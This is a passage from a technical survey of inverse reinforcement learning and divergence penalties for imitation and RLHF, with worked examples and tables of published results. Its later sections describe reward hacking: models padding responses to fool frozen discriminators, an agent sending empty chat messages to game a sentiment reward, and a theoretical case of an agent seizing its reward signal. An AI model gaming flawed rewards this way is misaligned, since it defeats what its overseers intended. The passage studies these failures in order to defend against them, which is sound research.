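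The two-state world shows what this freedom can hide. Suppose the expert now leaves A with probability 0.1 at each step, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. Both of these rewards explain the behaviour exactly:

| | Staying in A | Leaving A | Each step in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.244 |

Under reward 1, the expert dislikes leaving A. Under reward 2, leaving has no penalty of its own, but every step in B is slightly worse than a step in A. No number of recordings from this world could show which reward the expert has. But if B is changed to send the agent straight back to A, an expert with reward 1 still leaves 10 per cent of the time, while an expert with reward 2 leaves 37 per cent of the time because visits to B are now brief.

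### Evidence that narrows the choice

Observing the same expert in that changed world would settle the question. Cao and colleagues prove in general that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple statement of this precise condition. Identification fails if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second can turn the same reward into the same new reward. The two versions of the two-state world are different enough by this test.

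Passing it may not be enough in practice. Suppose B sends the agent back to A only 1 per cent of the time. The reward is still identifiable in principle, but the expert would leave in 10.0 per cent of choices under reward 1 and 10.9 per cent under reward 2. The designer would need more than 4,000 choices for the difference to be twice the standard error. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear algebra. If the equations that identify the reward are poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

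The expert's choices near a deadline also provide evidence about the reward. Only a final payoff follows the last step, so if the designer knows that payoff, the last choice shows how the actions' immediate rewards compare. Earlier choices can then determine how rewards compare between states. Cao and colleagues show when this works. The reward must stay the same over time, the expert must be able to reach every state, and the actions must lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The method also requires many recordings of the same task, since each one shows only one choice at each time step.

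Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the effort of recording experts in several environments. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the next environment to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They report that this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, and their guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of available environments grows.

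If the designer has recordings from only one environment, the alternative is an assumption. Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state. They split f into a reward and a shaping term,

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. For deterministic environments whose states are sufficiently linked, they prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant. In the two-state world, this assumption selects reward 2, the only one of the pair that ignores the action. It would do so even if the expert really disliked the act of leaving, and the recordings would give no warning.

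The AIRL experiments tested whether the learned reward still works when the environment changes. In a maze, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action led new agents along the old path, which the wall now blocked. The second test used a four-legged robot whose two front legs were shrunk and disabled after training. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. Ho and Ermon's policy, transferred directly, scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward yielded well under half of the achievable score.

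Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt performance when the environment doesn't change. On a simulated cheetah in its original environment, with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

Ni and colleagues also learn a state-only reward, but without the separate shaping network. They differentiate the divergence between state occupancies with respect to the reward's parameters, and alternate between training a policy on the current reward and improving the reward. This produces a fixed reward that can train new agents.

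### How counting errors become reward errors

Even if a model of the expert is exactly right, finite recordings make the reward uncertain. Take a one-step choice in which the driver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward). The odds of left against right are then the exponential of the reward gap, so the estimated gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. Its standard error is approximately

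√(1/n_left + 1/n_right),

where n_left and n_right are the counts.

| Left turns | Right turns | Estimated reward gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 900 | 100 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | undefined |

With nine left turns and one right turn, the usual 95 per cent interval for the log-odds of turning left runs from 0.13 to 4.26. The driver could be almost indifferent or could prefer left by 71 to 1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rarer action, so recording more left turns would hardly narrow the interval.

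One different turn changes the estimate from 2.20 to infinity. A common fix is to add a small number to each count, but the estimate then depends on that number. Adding 0.5 to the counts of 10 and 0 gives a gap of 3.04, and adding 0.01 gives 6.91. Ten left turns in a row do support a lower limit on the gap, which is 1.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

The same miscount matters much less for imitation, because the always-left agent is still within 0.10 of the driver in total variation. A dataset large enough for copying common behaviour may therefore be far too small for estimating a reward, which depends on how rarely the expert does the things it avoids.

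In Cao and colleagues' formula for longer tasks, errors in the estimated action probabilities pass through the logarithm, and errors in the estimated transitions multiply differences in v between states. If the recovered reward is within ε of the true reward for every state-action pair, an agent that maximises it can fall short of the optimal return by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 20. An error that consists only of shaping, however large, does not reduce the return until the environment changes.

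*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows for this imprecision in its goal, ε-transferability. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, training on that reward gives a policy within ε of optimal under the expert's true reward. The paper treats exact transfer (ε = 0) as unrealistic with finite data.

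### Errors that more recordings don't remove

Suppose the driver's real reward gap between left and right is 1. A driver who chose by reward alone would go left 73 per cent of the time. But this driver turns left out of habit on 63 per cent of drives, and so goes left 90 per cent of the time overall. After 10,000 drives, the estimated gap is 2.20, with a standard error of 0.03. Little noise remains, but the estimate is still 1.20 too high because the model treats every turn as a deliberate choice.

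Other limits have the same effect. A driver who can't see the shortcut behind the sofa, or whose remote control can't make the sharp turn, looks like one who dislikes the shortcut. Skalse and Abate study the problem of a wrong model of the expert in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The bounds in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* include an additional error term for the expert's suboptimality.

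A wrong assumption about how far ahead the expert plans can even reverse the inferred preference. In the two-state world, assume again that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert leaves A 10 per cent of the time. If the designer assumes γ = 0.9, the inferred reward for each step in B is 0.139 lower than in A, but with γ = 0.99 it is 0.083 higher. The model includes a bonus for randomness, and A offers two actions while B offers one, so a patient expert would stay in A to keep collecting the bonus even if B's reward were slightly higher. A real driver probably gets no such bonus. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods instead assume that the demonstrator ignores the future altogether.

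Mistakes are another source of bias. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, attribute them to limited attention and distractions, and cite professional basketball, which has 14.3 turnovers per game. An agent that matches the players' occupancy measure would also learn to lose the ball.

Their remedy is to ask people to score some of the recorded state-action pairs. A score is the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy. The people who give the scores need not be able to perform the task themselves, just as a spectator can recognise a bad pass. The optimal policy's occupancy is then

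ρ_opt(s,a) = score(s,a) × ρ_rec(s,a) / α,

where ρ_rec is the occupancy in the recordings and α is the average score. If a wrong turn accounts for 4 per cent of the recorded pairs and has a score of 0.1, and α is 0.5, its share falls to 0.8 per cent. One version of the method trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then reweights the recordings. Another adds non-optimal behaviour to the agent's side of the comparison instead. Wu and colleagues found that the second version learned more slowly but performed better.

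A mistake and a preference can produce exactly the same actions, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the recordings, such as the scores, an interview with the driver, or a comparison with what the driver does when the controls work properly.

### Chen and Xu's experiments

Chen and Xu claim that their agent can imitate an expert's "behavioral preference" while achieving a high return. They tested their method, with its added curiosity reward, in three grid worlds with one demonstration each. They compared it with PPO and A2C, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which had no demonstrations. The agent received 1 − 0.9n/N for reaching the goal after n steps, where N is the maximum number of steps, and nothing otherwise.

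| Grid world | Convergence of their method | Convergence of PPO | Average return of their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 14 × 14 | about 100 iterations | about 360 | 0.820 |
| Key and locked door, 14 × 14 | about 280 | about 380 | 0.962 |
| Four connected rooms, 8 × 8 each | about 300 | not within 460 | 0.963 |

A2C did not converge in any of them within 460 iterations. In the four rooms, PPO's average return was 0.293 and A2C's was 0.154.

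Removing the demonstration reward slowed learning in all three worlds, so the demonstration, or at least the reward computed from it, helped. Chen and Xu did not test their method without curiosity or compare it with POfD, an older method that has a similar demonstration reward and no curiosity, so the results don't show whether the new combination improves on POfD.

Some of the benefit may also come from the log D reward penalizing longer episodes. At D = ½ and the paper's chosen weight, it subtracts about 0.007 per step in the empty grid, while the task reward falls by 0.005 for each additional step. A control run with a constant reward would measure this effect.

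Chen and Xu tested preference on the empty grid. They trained one agent on each of two distinct demonstrations and measured each agent's similarity to its expert by a discriminator's average output.

| | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.910 | 0.586 |
| Their agent | 0.859 | 0.550 |
| PPO | 0.137 | 0.156 |
| A2C | 0.121 | 0.162 |
| Random policy | 0.135 | 0.194 |

PPO learned to reach the goal in this world but scored about the same as a random policy. Reaching the goal therefore doesn't by itself explain the agents' high scores, and the agents probably did follow routes similar to the demonstrated ones.

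The scores are weak evidence of anything more precise. They apparently come from the discriminators used in training, and every agent except PPO and A2C had been rewarded for raising them. The scores also depend on what the discriminator learned to reject. If the agent matched the expert, the discriminator's best output would be ½. A likely explanation for the expert score of 0.910 is that Chen and Xu trained the discriminator on stored rollouts from throughout training, including the agent's early, clumsy behaviour. If so, an output of 0.91 means that a pair is about ten times as common in the demonstration as in that mixture, not that the agent is 91 per cent like the expert.

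A discriminator's average output can also be higher for another agent than for the expert. The discriminator that separates the driver from the coin-tossing agent at the sofa has an average output of 0.595 for the driver and 0.643 for an agent that always goes left. Ranking agents by this average would therefore place the agent that always goes left above the driver in similarity to the driver.

### A test with held-out recordings and a fresh classifier

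A better test of imitation separates the data used for training from the data used for judging. It needs more than one recording from each expert, and could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the expert's recordings into three groups, keeping each recording whole.
2. Train the agent on the first group, then freeze its policy and generate new rollouts.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch to separate the second group from an equal number of these rollouts.
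4. Measure its accuracy on the third group and an equal number of further rollouts.

If a classifier separates expert from agent with accuracy p on a balanced test, the total variation distance between them is at least 2p − 1. An accuracy of 60 per cent shows a distance of at least 0.20, apart from sampling error. Accuracy near 50 per cent means only that this classifier did not separate them, so the designer should also check that it can separate the expert from an agent trained without demonstrations, and that it fails to separate two sets of recordings from the same expert.

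The classifier should judge whole runs, because a policy can match the expert's occupancy measure without producing similar runs. This test requires many runs. With 20 held-out recordings and 20 rollouts, the 95 per cent margin around an accuracy of 50 per cent is about 15 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a total variation of 0.31. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 runs in total.

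With two experts, the designer can also train a classifier to tell the experts' runs apart and then apply it to the agents' runs. If it assigns each agent's runs to the expert that agent learned from, the agents have learned what distinguishes the two experts, not just what all successful runs share.

Testing for preferences requires a change in the environment. Suppose one driver goes left because the route is shorter and another because it avoids the dog. The designer could move the dog to the left-hand route, record both drivers again, and keep these recordings out of training. Rewards recovered from each driver's old recordings should predict that the first driver still goes left and the second now goes right. A penalty based on the old recordings would pull an agent retrained in the new room to the left in both cases.

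## Using the penalty in language models and against reward hacking

Developers of language models routinely combine a reward with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which responses people prefer, and the reference π_ref is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence. The developer estimates it by sampling the trained model's responses y to a prompt x and averaging

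log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

This works because the reference model can give the probability of any text. Human writers can't give these probabilities, and closed commercial models usually return only text. A developer who wants a model to answer like a particular doctor or a closed model therefore has only samples of the expert's behaviour, as with the docking robot.

### Prefixes as states

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, treat writing as a decision process. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Each action appends its token to the prefix. Text written this way only grows, so there is only one route to any given prefix. The occupancy of a prefix s of n tokens, followed by the token x, is therefore a discounted probability:

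ρ(s,x) = (1 − γ) γⁿ P(s followed by x).

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, distinguish three levels at which a developer can compare model and expert:

- *Token-level matching* compares prefix-token pairs and gives a reward for every token.
- *Response-level matching* treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, which gets one reward.
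- *Feature-level matching* reduces each response to a few numbers, such as its length and a helpfulness score, and compares the distributions of those numbers.

When each whole response counts as one action, the model and the expert get the same prompts regardless of what they write, so a divergence between their occupancy measures equals the average divergence between their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore treat action and occupancy penalties as equivalent for ordinary chatbot training. They expect the two to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because each response then affects what the agent sees next.

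Few long prefixes occur more than once in a set of demonstrations, so a token-level discriminator has to generalise to nearly everything the model writes. Computing the penalty on features requires fewer demonstrations, but the model can then differ from the expert in any way the features omit without being penalised.

### Recovering from a wrong token

Ordinary language-model training is behavioural cloning, and its errors can compound. A model that picks a wrong token with probability 0.01 at each step writes 200 tokens without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. The forward KL divergence, which cloning minimises, is only 2.0 in this case. The training text has no examples of how to continue after a mistake.

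Cundy and Ermon compare occupancy measures instead, using text that the model generates as well as text from the dataset. They also add a backspace action that deletes the last token, since some mistakes have no sensible continuation. To teach the model to use it, they insert random wrong tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace.

Their method needs no discriminator. A language model computes a score ℓ(x|s) for each possible next token, and these scores determine its probabilities. Cundy and Ermon also use them to define a reward,

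r(s,x) = ℓ(x|s) − γV(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp ℓ(x|s),

where s′ is the prefix after the action and the sum runs over all actions. One network thus provides both the policy and the reward. Training raises this reward on the dataset's text, lowers it on the model's own text, and keeps it from growing too large on either.

On Llama-2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles web text, and ordinary training scored 0.85. Adding the backspace to ordinary training gave 0.84, so the backspace alone doesn't explain the gain. A simpler method that discourages repetition scored 0.89, within the reported error of SequenceMatch's score. On arithmetic, with 5,000 training questions, SequenceMatch beat both ordinary training and cloning, but only slightly when the training text contained no inserted mistakes. In four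 printed examples that began with wrong digits, the model deleted the digits every time and reached the correct answer twice, though the caption says three times.

### Imitating a closed model

The usual way to copy a closed model, the *teacher*, is to fine-tune a smaller *student* on its responses. *SODA* (2026) calls this the de facto baseline. It is behavioural cloning again. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead train a discriminator on the text of GPT-5-Chat and of the student. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a score f, and training minimises

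−log σ( f(teacher's response) − f(student's response) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The student's reward is f. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the best f is the log density ratio plus a constant for each prompt, which makes it the reverse-KL reward.

The student generates eight responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight from each response's reward, which removes the constant, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. As the student approaches the teacher, real differences in f shrink, but the division scales up whatever differences remain, including noise.

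Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts, far more data than the robot's designer had. They first fine-tuned the student for one pass over the teacher's text while also training the discriminator. Leaving out either part of this warm-up made the results worse. GPT-4o scored the responses. The table gives results for a student with 14 billion parameters, on prompts like those in training and on a separate dataset, Dolly.

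| | Score, similar prompts | Tokens | Score, Dolly | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Cloning | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Discriminator | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

The discriminator-trained student scored higher than both the cloned student and the teacher, but its responses were 33 per cent longer than the teacher's on similar prompts and 77 per cent longer on Dolly. The cloned student almost matched the teacher's length and shared more short word sequences with it. The scores are therefore evidence that the discriminator-trained student wrote better responses, rather than that it imitated the teacher more closely, and GPT-4o may also give longer responses higher scores. But human raters agreed with the ranking. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the discriminator-trained student more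 than half the time and the alternative less than 30 per cent of the time.

Chi and colleagues had to keep training the discriminator. When they froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

Ma and colleagues at Meta modified this method and tested it on the same teacher data. They replaced half of the student responses in each discriminator batch with stored ones from earlier in training, because a discriminator trained only on the latest responses can lose the ability to detect mistakes that the student has stopped making but could make again. Across two students, three judges and four benchmarks, this added 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points to the overall results. The discriminator's accuracy also fell below chance only once, compared with six times without the change.

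With these stored responses, as with Kostrikov and colleagues' replay buffer, the discriminator no longer estimates the density ratio for the current policy. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the student now does the same. If the stored responses are evenly split between A and B, the discriminator compares the teacher with a mixture of 65 per cent A and 35 per cent B. The reward for A is then 0.77 higher than the reward for B, although the two should be equal. Ma and colleagues' proof that storing responses makes the reward more accurate assumes that this kind of bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

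### Matching a few named features

Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, compares responses on eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers describing the topic, and length. The discriminator, D, is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model receives this reward once per response, so log D doesn't add a penalty for every token.

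A developer can read the regression's coefficients to see what it rewards, which is impossible with a large neural network. But if the averages of the features, their squares and their products match across the two sets of responses, the best regression outputs ½ everywhere, even if the responses differ in other ways.

The demonstrations came from language models, not people, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.1 wrote separate answers for adults and children, and one three-billion-parameter model learned to answer both audiences. The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

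| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (cloning) | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation after fine-tuning | 82.0% | not reported |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness reward after fine-tuning | 73.8% | not reported |

*Direct preference optimisation* trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own earlier responses, without a separate reward. Its confidence interval overlaps PARED's. PARED's advantage over the helpfulness and harmlessness reward suggests that the discriminator learned something useful about how to combine the features. But the order reversed when the trained model was Gemma 3-4B, with 61.8 per cent for PARED and 75.9 per cent for the simpler reward.

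The gains may not come from closer imitation. When PARED started from the original three-billion-parameter model, the distance between its features and the demonstrations' fell by 69 per cent. But the distance increased in the reported runs that started after fine-tuning, and that setting had the highest win rate. The win rates come from a single judge, and their intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

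When the discriminator was frozen, the model again exploited it by writing longer responses. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens after fine-tuning, and the discriminator usually rated these responses as more expert-like than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. The win rate was 58.1 per cent. When the discriminator was regularly refitted, average length stayed near 648 tokens. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one, at 83.7 against 84.6 per cent.

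Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, a method by Damani and colleagues that, unlike these three methods, adds a separate task reward. It applies a discriminator's score to responses that pass an automatic check, so that a model keeps the demonstrated qualities while solving the task. It too had trouble with length when the discriminator saw whole stories, and was more stable with summarised features.

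### Correlated proxies

The frozen discriminators failed through reward hacking, in which an agent increases a flawed reward without doing what the designer meant. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving. A *proxy* is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, the automated cars in their traffic simulator learned to block motorway on-ramps. This raised average speed because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

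The definition leads to a guarantee in a few steps. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them p (proxy) and t (true). Then

p = r t + e,

where e is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. It has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Averaging over the new policy π and rearranging gives

E_π[t] = (E_π[p] − E_π[e]) / r.

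The danger is that π raises p by raising e. Since e averages zero under the base policy,

E_π[e] = E_base[ (ρ_π/ρ_base − 1) e ].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² × √(1 − r²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of ρ_π from ρ_base. Therefore

E_π[t] ≥ (1/r) × ( E_π[p] − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy could be worse than the base.

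In the proxy's original units, maximising the bound means maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises it exactly can't be worse than the base. But the designer can't calculate r without the true reward, so in practice they have to try several values of λ.

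The training algorithm, ORPO, uses a discriminator to estimate d = log(ρ_π/ρ_base) and gives the agent the reward

proxy − (λ/√χ²) eᵈ.

The second term is the chi-squared reward given earlier, rescaled because the penalty is the square root of the divergence. Overestimating d by 1 multiplies this term by 2.7.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy measures in four environments: traffic, pandemic, glucose and a grid world. The pandemic proxy ignores the political downsides of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy prioritizes keeping insulin costs low. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best weight, with occupancy measured over state-action pairs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

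| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

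Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The occupancy penalty's advantage is clearest for glucose, where its chi-squared version closed 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the action penalties didn't improve on the base policy. It closed only 11 per cent of the gap for the pandemic. In traffic, it closed 84 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the better action penalty, and this difference was larger than the standard deviation between runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have, although the occupancy and chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights.

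A fifth experiment used RLHF, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs, but the chi-squared results varied less.

In all these experiments, the researchers could run the base policy at will, but when the expert's policy is unknown, the designer has only recordings of the expert. The chi-squared divergence from those recordings is infinite if the agent ever does something they don't contain, so the penalty depends on how the discriminator generalises. The designer could instead clone the expert and use the clone as the base policy, but the guarantee would then apply to the clone rather than the expert.

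### Why a penalty towards an imitator can fail

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty towards an imitator can't be relied on to keep an agent close to the person being imitated. Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose a driver never reverses into the wall, but an imitator gives this a probability of 1 per cent. KL(driver‖imitator) is only about 0.01, so the imitator scores well by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent‖driver) is infinite.

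An agent that seeks reward can make this much worse by choosing the imitator's most rewarding mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove a result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the recordings. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on pursues the agent's reward almost perfectly.
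2. The recordings can't distinguish the two programs. If the variant is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times as much weight.
3. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the variant therefore incurs a KL penalty of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), over its whole remaining lifetime.

The extra length Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More recordings don't help much, because there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't happened yet. If the reward is flawed, pursuing it almost perfectly could include taking control of the reward signal, even if the person would never do so.

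No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Δ also includes the code for finding a good policy, which may not be short. But the penalty stays the same however long the agent acts, while the total allowed by a per-token limit grows with each token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10,000 nats over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total.

They looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. The trained agent played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and its policy was designed to keep its KL divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per chat. The agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a chat contains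 several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

If Mixtral behaves a certain way in about one in 22,000 chats, a budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to behave that way almost every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond as the agent did, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's chats to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit the probability an imitator assigns to simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, and it used only a few training runs.

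Their remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of the driver assign left probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and right the rest. The pessimistic imitator then goes left with probability 0.7, never goes right, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so KL(agent‖imitator) is at least as large as KL(agent‖person). Keeping the agent's KL divergence from the imitator within a limit therefore keeps its divergence from the person within the same limit.

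Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The agent also needs someone to ask, although it asks less often over time. Staying close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward pessimistic instead. Removing the KL penalty made results much worse with an ordinary learned reward but better with the pessimistic one. Pessimism reduces the agent's incentive to exploit errors in the reward, but it does not improve a model of the expert.

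### How far occupancy matching avoids the objection

Cohen and colleagues don't discuss occupancy matching, and their theorem doesn't directly cover it. A discriminator trained on real demonstrations avoids part of the problem because there is no fixed imitator to exploit. If the recorded lessons contain no long silences, the discriminator can learn that silent chats come from the agent, which lowers the demonstration reward for those chats. This works only for behaviour that the agent shows during training and that the discriminator can detect.

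The choice of divergence still matters because a Jensen-Shannon penalty has a maximum, so a large enough gain in a flawed reward outweighs it. In a related result, Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person's exact policy.

If the designer clones the expert and runs the clone as the base policy, the original objection applies again, because the clone's occupancy measure includes its mistakes. A chi-squared penalty penalises exploiting rare mistakes more heavily than KL does. Making a one-in-100 behaviour certain incurs a penalty of 4.6 under KL and 9.9 under √χ², while for a one-in-22,000 behaviour the penalties are 10 and 148. The √χ² penalty is still finite, whereas a penalty towards the real expert would be infinite for something the expert never does.

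Occupancy matching doesn't help when the environment, rather than the agent, creates a new situation. For example, if a fire blocks the driver's usual corridor for the first time, the recordings don't show what the driver would do. The pessimistic imitator has no evidence either, but it is designed to ask for help.
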